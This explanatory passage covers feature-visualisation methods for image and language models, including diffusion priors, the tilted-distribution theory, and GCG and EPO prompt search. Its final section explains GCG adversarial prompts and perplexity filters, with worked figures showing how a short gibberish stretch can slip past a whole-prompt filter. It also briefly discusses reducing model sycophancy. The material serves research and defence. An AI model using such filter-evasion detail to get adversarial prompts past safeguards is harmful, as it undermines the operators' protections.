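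Some of the gains may arise because a cue helps Stable Diffusion draw the right object. "A picture of a puck" scored 0%, and mentioning ice hockey raised this to 79%. The classifier may rely on hockey players, or Stable Diffusion may not have drawn a recognisable puck without the cue.

One of DEXTER's reports suggests that the problem is real. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data with too many women in the older group. The report on that group correctly mentions a predominance of women, but it also describes youthful features and lighter skin, which nobody had introduced deliberately. Youthful features would be a strange thing for a classifier to associate with people in their fifties, and they could easily come from the kind of faces Stable Diffusion tends to draw.

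### Visualising features inside a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, study the diffusion model itself. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation (LVO), shows what activates SAE latents in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the same network is both the object of study and the source of natural images. LVO works as follows:

1. Run the model on its training images and find up to three denoising steps at which the SAE latent is most often among the most active. A latent may respond to different things early and late in the process, so each step gets its own visualisation.
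2. Generate a starting image while adding the SAE latent's direction to the layer's activations. This is known as steering.
3. Convert the starting image into the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion works, and adjust that form for 100 gradient steps to raise the activation.
4. Convert the result back into pixels.

Random shifts, frequency filtering and a few penalties also constrain the search. Two of the penalties are new and keep the compressed values in the range that Stable Diffusion's decoder can turn into a normal picture. Values outside that range give oversaturated colours.

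The learned prior is weaker here than in DEXTER because it only supplies the starting image, and the search can then move away from it. The prior was still essential, because when Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from random noise instead, every case they tested collapsed into high-frequency noise.

Their best example is an SAE latent whose constructed images show coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. Its dataset examples share this diagonal arrangement, but their subjects vary so much that the pattern is hard to notice. The strongest constructed image reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation.

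The starting image helps to check the objection about priors. The steered images for this latent showed no consistent diagonal, so the later search must have produced it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also compared several random seeds and found that a house-like shape was an artefact, because it appeared for unrelated channels whenever they used the same seed. They kept the steering weak enough that the search would not merely reproduce the starting image, but this did not always work. Another SAE latent produced clear human figures at two denoising steps, but at a third it produced plain images resembling the starting image, with an activation of only 1.8.

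Constraints may also help the search. One SAE latent first produced a muddy texture, but with stronger random transformations it produced cables, which also appear in its dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the constraint helped the search leave a poor local optimum. That is plausible, but they judged the improvement by eye and do not compare the activations before and after. A high activation also does not guarantee a clear image. One ordinary channel in the same layer reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, and still gave a confusing mixture of fur, eyes and paws.

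All of these results come from one layer of one model. Szokalski and Modrzejewski say that many SAE latents produced clear pictures, but they don't give a number.

### The closest distribution to natural images

In the methods above, researchers balance activation against naturalness by trial and error. Zhou and colleagues define the best balance mathematically. They look for a probability distribution over images rather than a single image. Among the distributions whose images reach a chosen average activation `m`, they pick the one closest to the distribution of natural images.

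They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution `q` and the natural distribution `p`, it is

`KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )`

where the sum runs over all images. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as `q` favours images that are rare under `p`. The distribution that meets the requirement with the smallest divergence is

`q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z`

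- `p(x)` is the probability of image `x` among natural images.
- `s(x)` is its activation, which earlier formulas called `f(x)`.
- `β` is zero or a positive number that sets how much activation counts. Raising it raises the average activation, so a researcher increases it until the average reaches `m`.
- `exp(β s(x))` is the factor by which a high activation makes an image more likely.
- `Z` is the sum of `p(x) exp(β s(x))` over all images. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

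Zhou and colleagues call this a soft constraint because only the average activation has to reach `m`. A hard cut-off instead discards every image below some activation and keeps the rest in their natural proportions, much as researchers do when they collect dataset examples above a threshold.

The difference is visible in a small example with a feature related to tennis and only three possible images: a lawn, a court with painted lines, and a tennis ball. With `β = ln 6` (about 1.79), each extra unit of activation multiplies an image's weight by 6.

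| Image | `p(x)` | `s(x)` | `p(x) exp(β s(x))` | Soft constraint, `q(x)` | Hard cut-off, `s ≥ 1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Court lines | 0.16 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Tennis ball | 0.04 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 1.00 | – | `Z` = 3.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both constraints raise the average activation from 0.24 among natural images to 1.2, but the soft constraint produces a distribution closer to the natural one, with a KL divergence of 0.99 compared with 1.61 for the hard cut-off. The hard cut-off also gives 80% of its weight to the image that only just passes, so a researcher who looked at a few samples might conclude that the feature detects painted lines.

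The proof that nothing does better is short. For any distribution `r`,

`KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β × (average activation under r) − ln Z`

If `r` reaches the required average `m`, the last two terms together are at least `βm − ln Z`, which is the divergence of `q`. The first term is never negative and is zero only when `r` equals `q`. In the example, the hard cut-off has the same average activation as `q`, so its extra divergence of 0.62 equals its distance from `q`.

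### The most probable image and a typical one

Once `q` is fixed, a researcher can either search for its most probable image or draw samples from it, and the results can be very different. In the tennis example, the most probable image is the ball, but 55% of samples show something else. The difference becomes far larger when an image has many parts that can vary.

If an image has 1,000 patches, each independently smooth with probability 0.6 or textured with probability 0.4, the most probable image is smooth everywhere, because each patch is more likely to be smooth. But nearly every sample has between 350 and 450 textured patches, and the probability of drawing the completely smooth image is about 10^−222. Any one image with 400 textured patches is less probable than the smooth image, but there are so many such images that a sample is far more likely to be one of them. Patches in real images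 are not independent, which changes the numbers but does not remove the effect.

Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in `d` dimensions. Its most probable point is the centre, but samples lie about `√d` away from it. A sample falls within half that distance with probability at most `e^(−9d/64)`, which is below 10^−61 for 1,000 dimensions.

A method that returns one optimum of `f(x) − λR(x)` is finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to `exp(f(x) − λR(x))`. The penalty is a crude substitute for `p`, the distribution of natural images, and may treat smooth images, for instance, as the most likely. A perfect model of natural images would remove this error, but the search would still return a peak, which may look unlike almost every sample from the distribution. Repeating the search does not solve this if the results all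 lie close to the same peak.

Adding random noise at each step can turn the search into a sampler, as *Plug & Play Generative Networks* had recognised. Each step of its method combines a push towards the class, a push towards natural images, and noise. In the notation above, the method aims to sample from `q`, with `β = 1` and the logarithm of the class probability as `s(x)`.

Like a caricature, an untypical image may show what raises a feature's activation more clearly than a typical image would. But it is a mistake to treat the image's overall look as typical of what the feature responds to.

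### Tests of the soft constraint

Zhou and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane, where they could calculate everything. The natural distribution consisted of four clusters, and the activation of a point depended on its direction from the centre. They adjusted a soft constraint and a hard cut-off to the same average activation, and measured how far each moved the distribution. Their measure, total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. (It is not the smoothness penalty called total variation.)

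| Average activation | Soft constraint | Hard cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The soft constraint stayed closer at every level and changed less when the required activation rose slightly. Since the proof already guarantees an advantage in KL divergence, the test mainly shows that the advantage is sizeable and also holds under another measure. A companion test against penalised optimisation is less informative, because the penalty there favoured points higher in the plane regardless of the natural distribution.

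For real images, Zhou and colleagues approximate `q` with EnergyDPS. At every denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the finished image. EnergyDPS measures the feature's activation on that prediction and nudges the unfinished image in the direction that raises it. Sampling exactly from `q` would require a correction that nobody knows how to calculate in general, so the proof applies only approximately to the generated images.

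EnergyDPS was compared with other methods on 100 randomly chosen SAE latents with high activations in DINOv3, a vision model from 2025. The settings were chosen so that all methods reached similar activation levels. Image quality was scored automatically with QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people and two AI models also looked at four images per latent and rated how clearly the images shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4.

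| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Four people, range of mean ratings | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 1.02–2.77 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.31–2.24 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.31–3.57 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, and their written descriptions of its images also agreed more closely. The size of its lead is uncertain, since one rater scored it only 0.13 points above MACO and another 2.55. The ratings also do not show whether the shared concept was the right one, because a generator that draws recognisable objects makes some concept easier to see even if it is the wrong one. The study did not include dataset examples, which are the standard tool, so it does not show whether EnergyDPS improves on them.

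The results also show the limits of steering through words. For an SAE latent that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Its prompts work well for classes, which have names, but many features inside a network have no name.

EnergyDPS takes about 96 seconds per image, twice as long as MACO, and its results depend on the generator. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that a visualisation always depends on the chosen prior, and warn that a natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. In the formula, `q(x)` is a multiple of `p(x)`, so an image with zero probability under the prior keeps zero probability however strongly it activates the feature.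 A prior that ruled out the scanner grid from the earlier example would hide it.

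## The fluency penalty for text, step by step

For text, a language model can serve as the learned prior. It is easier to use than an image generator because it gives the exact probability of any text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A text's cross-entropy can therefore be calculated in one pass through the model, but finding a natural text that activates a chosen feature is much harder.

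### Searching between words

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that the word "green" can't be changed gradually into the word "red". But a language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can change gradually. Researchers therefore initially tried searching over embeddings and then replacing each result with the nearest real word.

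Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small network for image captions. The optimised embeddings were far from those of any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest one (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Replacing them with real words produced lower activations than phrases found by searching a corpus.

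The Gumbel-softmax method worked better. It lets each position hold a weighted mixture of words, such as 60% "pizza" and 40% "sandwich". It adds random noise and slowly lowers a setting called the temperature, which pushes each mixture towards a single word. For one neuron, the phrase in the corpus that activated it most strongly was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. Gumbel-softmax found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64.5.

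On BERT, a much more complex model, the same method became unreliable. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten real sentences with the highest activations, expecting the search to raise its activation. In one run the activation rose from 0.044 to 0.057, but other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with.

They traced one failure to the falling temperature. The word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but it had a very low weight in the mixture. As the temperature fell, "hands" dropped out permanently, leaving only word fragments with low activations. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to tokens with similar embeddings. A gradient-based search is unlikely to find such a word because nothing near it raises the activation.

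### The GCG token swap

GCG keeps its input as real tokens throughout, so it doesn't need to convert embeddings back into words. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to search for adversarial prompts, but the same procedure can maximise an activation.

It relies on a different way of writing down a token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position in the prompt becomes a list of 50,000 numbers. All of them are 0 except for a single 1, which marks the token at that position. Multiplying this "one-hot" list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the network's output stays the same. The gradient, however, now has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including those that are absent from the prompt. If `g[i, b]` is the entry for token `b` at position `i`, the estimated effect of replacing token `a` with `b` is

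`f(new prompt) − f(old prompt) ≈ g[i, b] − g[i, a]`

A prompt of 12 tokens allows about 600,000 single swaps, and one gradient calculation gives an estimate for all of them. GCG uses the estimates as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the current prompt.
2. At each position, shortlist the `k` tokens with the best estimates.
3. Create a batch of candidates by swapping in random tokens from the shortlist.
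4. Run the network on every candidate, keep the one with the highest activation, and repeat.

The fourth step is necessary because the gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Suppose each embedding is a single number `e`, and the activation is `6e − e²`. The current token has `e = 1`, so the activation is 5 and the slope is 4. For a token with `e = 2`, the estimated gain is 4 and the true gain is 3. For a token with `e = 6`, the estimated gain is 20, but the activation falls from 5 to 0. The shortlist would rank this harmful token first, and only running the network would reveal the mistake.

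Real shortlists are noisy too. Cardoso and colleagues revisited earlier GCG runs for 50 SAE latents and generated extra swaps at each step. Swaps near the top of a 1,024-token shortlist raised the activation hardly more often than those near the bottom, although they produced a disproportionate share of the largest gains. The researchers also drew replacements from the language model's predictions. Many of the helpful ones had poor gradient estimates, and those at the very bottom of the ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting.

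A noisy estimate can still be useful. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) searched for prompts that reduce unwanted traits in language models. Replacing the gradient shortlist with random tokens made the results worse for all nine combinations of model and task.

### The EPO objective

Fluency penalties for prompts predate EPO (Evolutionary Prompt Optimization). *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) describes a search for prompts that help a model label texts correctly. Its objective is a weighted sum of task success and the prompt's log-probability, with weights that add up to one.

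Thompson and colleagues applied the idea to activations inside the model. For a prompt `t` of `n` tokens, EPO maximises

`L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ C(t)`

where `f(t)` is the activation and `C(t)` is the mean cross-entropy:

`C(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)`

The weight `λ` sets the trade-off between activation and mean cross-entropy. With `λ = 2`, lowering the mean cross-entropy by 1 offsets a loss of 2 units of activation.

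The language model that measures fluency can differ from the one under study, as long as both divide text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that measuring fluency with a larger model produced prompts that were easier for people to understand, but for simplicity they used Pythia-12B as both models in their published experiments.

No single value of `λ` suits every neuron. Among the prompts listed for a neuron in layer 7, the best at `λ = 2` is "). The reason why Dadaab was created, and the", with an activation of 0.22, only 6% of the highest in the list. For a neuron in layer 12, the same `λ` selects a prompt with an activation of 4.61, which is 68% of the highest. A slightly different sentence, "The reason why Dadaab was created initially — the", raises the layer 7 neuron's activation to 1.98, at a perplexity of 112 instead of 41. Anyone who used `λ = 2` for every neuron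 would miss this prompt and might wrongly conclude that the layer 7 neuron barely responds to readable text.

### How EPO searches

EPO avoids choosing one `λ` in advance by searching with eight values at once, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. In the Pythia experiments, the procedure was:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, one for each `λ`.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the penalised objective and shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
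3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and swap one token in each copy for a random one from the shortlist. This gives 256 candidates.
4. Measure the activation and cross-entropy of every candidate. For each `λ`, keep the candidate with the highest `L_λ`.
5. Every 30 rounds, draw a random `λ` between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that scores best at that value, and discard the other seven.
6. Stop after 300 rounds.

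All eight values of `λ` share one pool of candidates in step 4. A descendant of a gibberish prompt can therefore become the best fluent prompt, and one candidate can be selected at several values. When Thompson and colleagues required a different candidate for each value, EPO performed substantially worse. With a single prompt and `λ = 0`, EPO reduces to GCG.

Step 5 restarts the search because both EPO and GCG often get stuck in local optima. A restart makes the results worse at first, since it discards seven of the eight prompts, but within about ten rounds the new prompts are typically much better at every level of fluency.

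The penalty can create local optima of its own when a word consists of two tokens. Suppose the vocabulary splits "umbrella" into "umb" and "rella", and "raincoat" into "rain" and "coat". Changing "umbrella" to "raincoat" one token at a time means passing through "umbcoat" or "rainrella". Both are very improbable, so the search may never reach "raincoat", even if it is as fluent as "umbrella" and activates the neuron more strongly. Later versions of EPO add other kinds of changes, such as insertions and deletions, and Graham and colleagues also use language models to rewrite parts of the prompt.

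In the rough experience of Thompson and colleagues, a shorter shortlist leads to faster progress but much less fluent prompts. They used 32 tokens per position for adversarial prompts and 512 for feature visualisation. They did not test the settings systematically, and they warn that EPO fails to produce fluent text when the settings are poor.

EPO returns a set of prompts called a Pareto frontier. A prompt belongs to the frontier if no other prompt found has both a higher activation and a lower cross-entropy. The prompts range from fluent text with modest activations to gibberish with high ones, so the researcher can compare them and decide after the search how much fluency to give up.

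### A worked example with "dog"

Thompson and colleagues first tested EPO on the output of Pythia-12B, looking for prompts after which the model would predict the token "dog". They maximised the logit difference rather than an activation. This difference is the model's raw score for "dog" minus its score for the most likely alternative. A difference of 3.24 means that "dog" is `e^3.24`, or about 26, times as probable as the most likely alternative. They rejected prompts that already contained "dog", because otherwise the search often repeated the word.

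The table compares three of the resulting prompts. Which one scores highest depends on `λ`. The last three columns give the score `L_λ`, which is the logit difference minus `λ` times the cross-entropy.

| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | `λ = 0.1` | `λ = 1` | `λ = 10` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 4.57 | 6,718 | 8.812 | **3.69** | −4.24 | −83.55 |
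| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 3.24 | 208 | 5.336 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.12 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 0.97 | 91 | 4.512 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.15** |

At `λ = 1`, the middle prompt scores `3.24 − 5.336 = −2.10`. The top prompt has a higher logit difference, but its higher cross-entropy reduces its score to `4.57 − 8.812 = −4.24`.

Two prompts tie when the difference in activation equals `λ` times the difference in cross-entropy. The top and middle prompts therefore tie at

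`λ = (4.57 − 3.24) / (8.812 − 5.336) = 0.38`

and the middle and bottom prompts tie at

`λ = (3.24 − 0.97) / (5.336 − 4.512) = 2.75`

The top prompt scores best when `λ` is below 0.38, the middle one when it is between 0.38 and 2.75, and the bottom one when it is above 2.75. Raising `λ` from 0.5 to 2.5 therefore doesn't change which prompt scores best, but raising it from 2.5 to 3 replaces a fragment about a canine with a sentence about something that startles "your" dog. A researcher who fixed `λ` in advance would see only one of these prompts.

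The full list for "dog" has seven prompts, and each is the best of the seven at some value of `λ`. The four that are not in the table replace the other three in parts of the ranges above. For example, one with a logit difference of 3.59 and a perplexity of 341 is best when `λ` is between about 0.33 and 0.71. The three prompts in the table are still best at 0.1, 1 and 10.

### The penalty as a tilted distribution

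The EPO objective is closely related to the distribution that Zhou and colleagues use for images, `q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z`. For text, `p(t)` is the language model's probability for the whole prompt. Since `C(t)` is the mean surprise over `n` tokens, `p(t) = exp(−n C(t))`. Substituting this, writing `f` for the activation and taking logarithms gives

`ln q(t) = β f(t) − n C(t) − ln Z`

`ln q(t) = β [ f(t) − (n/β) C(t) ] − ln Z`

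For prompts of a given length, `β` and `Z` are constants, so the most probable prompt under `q` is the one that maximises the expression in square brackets. That expression is the EPO objective with `λ = n/β`. The best prompt at a given `λ` is therefore the most probable prompt under the tilted distribution with

`β = n/λ`

For a 12-token prompt, `λ = 10` gives `β = 1.2`, so each extra unit of activation multiplies the prompt's probability by `e^1.2`, or about 3.3, relative to other prompts. With `λ = 1`, `β` is 12 and the factor is about 163,000. With `λ = 0.1`, `β` is 120 and the factor is about 10^52, so fluency has little influence unless two prompts have nearly the same activation.

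The "dog" prompts illustrate this. Pythia-12B gives the bottom prompt about 20,000 times the probability of the middle one, but the middle prompt's logit difference is 2.27 higher. At `λ = 10`, that difference raises the middle prompt's relative probability under `q` by a factor of only 15, so the bottom prompt is still about 1,300 times as probable. At `λ = 1`, the factor is about 7 × 10^11, which makes the middle prompt 34 million times as probable as the bottom one.

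In the formula, the effect of a given `λ` also depends on the prompt's length, because the penalty uses the average cross-entropy instead of the total. With `λ = 1`, `β` is 12 for a 12-token prompt and 20 for a 20-token prompt. Keeping `β` constant would require raising `λ` in proportion to the length.

EPO searches for the peaks of these distributions rather than sampling from them. As with images, the most probable text may be unlike nearly all the texts drawn from the distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead uses token swaps to sample from the distribution `p(x) exp(s(x)/T) / Z`, where `s(x)` is the model's raw score for a chosen output token. This distribution has the same form, with `T = λ/n`.

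Their sampler picks a position at random and draws a replacement token, favouring tokens with better gradient estimates. It then accepts or rejects the swap at random, with a probability set by a standard rule, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Unlike GCG, which always keeps its best candidate, the sampler sometimes accepts a worse text. The acceptance probabilities ensure that, over a long run, each text appears in proportion to its probability under the distribution.

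Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate how often small models produce very rare outputs, so their work doesn't test feature visualisation. Their `p(x)` also draws every token independently, so typical samples are not fluent. A sampler for readable text would need a language model as `p(x)`, and the dependence between tokens might make the sampler explore much more slowly.

### The "example" neuron

The most detailed study of EPO concerns the neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that responds to phrases introducing an example. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. For prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6, so some runs found no fluent prompt that activated the neuron. The search can get stuck despite the penalty and restarts, so one failed run is weak evidence about a neuron.

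These prompts come from different runs:

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |

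The first prompt activates the neuron strongly and is slightly more predictable than the average twelve-token slice of the Pile, the text corpus that supplied the dataset examples. Misspellings such as "exmaple" and stacked phrases such as "i.e. for example" appeared mostly in less fluent prompts. Thompson and colleagues conclude from the stacked phrases that the neuron responds to several phrases, and more strongly when more than one is present.

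That explanation is plausible, but the listed prompts are weak evidence for it. The first and last prompts both end in "so for example", yet their activations are 7.34 and 10.13, so the earlier words must matter too. The stacked "ie example, if" has a lower activation than the ordinary "so for example" in the first prompt. A cleaner test would compare activations for the same sentence with one phrase and with several.

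Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with the 64 strongest dataset examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, well within the range of ordinary text, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those examples. EPO's prompts therefore did not have to be gibberish to beat the dataset examples, at least for this neuron and with 60 runs to choose from.

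Higher activations did not always lead to an explanation. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO found prompts that exceeded the best dataset example, which had an activation of 4.6. The strongest prompts contained component words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list numbers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what, if anything, these have in common.

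### Random directions

A neuron that responds to a few phrases may be unusually easy to visualise. Thompson and colleagues therefore also tested random directions in Pythia-12B's residual stream, the list of 5,120 numbers for each token that every layer reads and updates. They chose 50 directions at each of seven layers and compared three ways of finding a prompt whose activation lies far along each direction: drawing 1,024 random strings of tokens, searching 100 million tokens of the Pile, and running EPO. To make the directions comparable, they measured every result in standard deviations above the mean for random strings.

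EPO found higher activations than the dataset search when all its prompts counted, whatever their cross-entropy. When EPO prompts counted only if their cross-entropy was below 6, the two methods gave broadly similar results, with the dataset search slightly ahead.

The comparison was a little unfair to EPO, because the dataset examples did not have to meet the same cross-entropy limit of 6, which real text sometimes exceeds. On the other hand, the dataset search covered only a fifth as much text as in the "example" study. So for random directions, EPO's higher activations came mainly from texts unlike those in the corpus.

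The difference from the "example" neuron may be due to the targets. A phrase such as "so for example" is only three or four tokens long and fits into almost any sentence, so adding it reduces fluency only slightly. A random direction overlaps slightly with many features, and probably no short phrase activates it strongly. Raising its activation then requires changes throughout the prompt, each of which is likely to make the text less natural.

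### SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues suggested targeting SAE latents next. According to Cardoso and colleagues, Shabalin and colleagues (2024) showed that EPO also works on these latents and produces moderately interpretable prompts.

Shabalin and colleagues worked with two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. Their first target was a GPT-2 latent that seems to respond to text about legalisation. On the first attempt, EPO found a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more strongly than any example in about three million tokens of real text. This corpus is much smaller than those in the Pythia experiments, so its highest activation was easier to exceed.

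For Gemma, they used 20-token prompts, eight values of `λ` from 1 to 20, and 750 rounds with 128 candidates per value. By the formula above, `β` ranged from 20 down to 1. They also changed how EPO makes candidates:

- Replacement tokens come from the language model's predictions, given the preceding text, so most of them fit what comes before.
- In a fifth of cases, the search ignores the gradient shortlist and relies on these predictions alone.
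- A candidate can differ from its parent in several tokens, which gives the search a way to replace a two-token word.
- One candidate in ten also has a token moved to another position.

The range of trade-offs was useful for a latent that responds to the word "quite". Some of the prompts that activated it most strongly only repeated "quite" many times, so Shabalin and colleagues showed more fluent prompts with lower activations instead.

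### What the penalty itself contributes

The penalty also made many of the Gemma prompts begin with odd fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu". It favoured these fragments because Gemma gave them a high probability at the very start of a text, where the only context was a marker for the beginning. Shabalin and colleagues had first suspected the new way of choosing candidates, but the fragments remained when they switched it off.

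For example, suppose the model gives "increa" a probability of 1 in 5 as the first token, and a normal opening word 1 in 20,000. Their surprises are 1.6 and 9.9, so in a 20-token prompt, choosing "increa" instead of the normal word lowers the mean cross-entropy by 8.3/20, or about 0.41. At `λ = 10`, this improves the objective as much as about 4 more units of activation would, even if the fragment is unrelated to the feature.

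Shabalin and colleagues solved the problem by placing the usual opening of a chat message before the prompt. The first tokens then made sense but were not very varied. The fragments show that a fluency penalty favours any text to which the language model assigns high probability, even when the model is wrong. A reader who did not know about them might have taken "increa" for a clue about the latent.

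Ordinary-looking words can mislead in the same way. Thompson and colleagues swapped out individual tokens to see which ones mattered, and found that an early-layer neuron depended almost entirely on the last few tokens of its prompt. For such a neuron, the fluency penalty largely determines the rest of the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues had the same problem with a latent that responds to warnings about explicit material. A stronger penalty easily made the earlier text more fluent, but didn't help to explain the latent. Similarly, an image generator might draw a table and dark room around a flame. Swapping tokens one at a time is a simple way to detect this kind of text.

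### Two features at once

Because EPO can maximise any quantity that has a gradient, Shabalin and colleagues also tried to activate two GPT-2 latents with one token. One was the legalisation latent, and the other responds to Wonder Woman. Simply adding the two activations would let the search maximise one and neglect the other, so they used

`(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10`

where `a` and `b` are the two activations, shifted by a constant and with negative values set to zero. This rewards balance. If `a` and `b` are both 5, the result is 5,120. If they are 9 and 1, it is about 3,260, and if they are 10 and 0, it is only 10.

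Even with this formula, they found prompts that activated both latents on the same token only when they set the fluency penalty close to zero. They also tried for a few minutes to write such a prompt by hand and failed. Their best attempt mentioned Wonder Woman and legal cannabis and ended in "Wonder-weed", but "Wonder-" activated one latent and "weed" the other.

There are two possible explanations. Fluent texts that strongly activate both latents on one token may hardly exist, in which case no search could find them. Or they may exist, but the search can't reach them because every path to them goes through less fluent text. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, though the failure to write such a text by hand slightly favours the first. Cardoso and colleagues later found that some pairs of latents are incompatible, and had more success when one latent responded to a particular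 word and the other to a broad topic.

### Persona directions

In 2026, Saini and colleagues used the EPO objective to change how a model behaves. They compared the model's average activations on texts that show an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), with its average activations on texts that do not. The difference gave them a "persona direction" for the trait. They then searched for eight-token prompts that move the model's internal state away from that direction, with cross-entropy as the penalty. In a second version, they built the direction from the 20 SAE latents that differed most between the two sets of texts. They attached each prompt to a changing batch of questions so that the prompts would work in many contexts.

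On one sycophancy test, Llama 3.1 8B chose the sycophantic answer 72% of the time without a prompt and 50% with one, the rate for an unbiased model. For Gemma 3 4B, the rate fell from 82% to 63%. Part of the effect may have little to do with sycophancy, because the sycophantic answer was often labelled "A" and some of the prompts contained the letter "b", which makes the model more likely to answer "B".

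The prompts were often hard to read despite the penalty. One for Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,", which is fairly fluent but has no obvious connection with sycophancy. Another, meant to reduce false answers, was "bob Ancat example, Cat theyena". Saini and colleagues found that the prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent. They therefore treat cross-entropy as a measure of how close a prompt is to the model's training data, not how readable it is.

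Starting the search from a natural sentence instead of random tokens kept the prompts closer to ordinary language, and they lost little of their effect. For example, the search started from "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully.", which had an error rate of 71%, and produced "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which had an error rate of 52%.

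## How a fluency penalty differs from a perplexity filter and from adversarial prompt search

EPO uses cross-entropy as a penalty. Companies that run a language model can also use cross-entropy to screen incoming prompts, and people who search for adversarial prompts can add it to their objective. Much of the early reasoning about fluent prompts comes from this adversarial work, and only some of it applies when the goal is to understand a feature.

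### How a perplexity filter works

A perplexity filter is an accept-or-reject rule that a defender applies to a prompt before the model responds. A language model calculates the prompt's cross-entropy `C(t)`, and the filter accepts the prompt only if

`C(t) < T`

where `T` is a threshold that the defender chose in advance. A threshold of 6 on cross-entropy is the same as a threshold of `e^6`, or about 403, on perplexity. The rule takes no account of what the prompt asks for.

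An average over the whole prompt can hide a short strange stretch. Suppose a prompt has 120 tokens, of which 108 are ordinary text with an average surprise of 3.7, the mean for short slices of the Pile. The other 12 are as improbable as the "OPLE COURT" prompt, with an average surprise of 12.0. The table shows the results of applying a threshold of 6 to the whole prompt and to windows of 12 tokens.

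| Text measured | Calculation | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | (108 × 3.7 + 12 × 12.0) / 120 | 4.53 | 93 | Accept |
| Window of ordinary text | – | 3.7 | 40 | Accept |
| Window covering the strange stretch | – | 12.0 | 163,000 | Reject |
| Window covering half of it | (6 × 3.7 + 6 × 12.0) / 12 | 7.85 | 2,570 | Reject |

A windowed filter rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold, so it catches this prompt, which the whole-prompt filter misses. The windows can be separate chunks, or a single window can slide along the text one token at a time.

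However, checking more windows also raises the chance of a false alarm. With the Pile's standard deviation of 1.1, about 1.8% of ordinary windows exceed 6 if the values follow a bell curve. A prompt of 120 tokens has ten separate windows, so if these vary independently, about 17% of ordinary prompts contain at least one above the threshold. A defender therefore needs a higher threshold for windows than for whole prompts.

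### How well filters have performed

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, soon after GCG appeared. Their adversarial prompts contained 20 tokens that GCG had chosen without regard for fluency. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a standard collection of harmful requests written in plain English. All of those requests therefore passed, as intended, because the filter was meant to detect optimised gibberish rather than harmful content. For the windowed filter, they used chunks of ten tokens and took the highest perplexity of any chunk.

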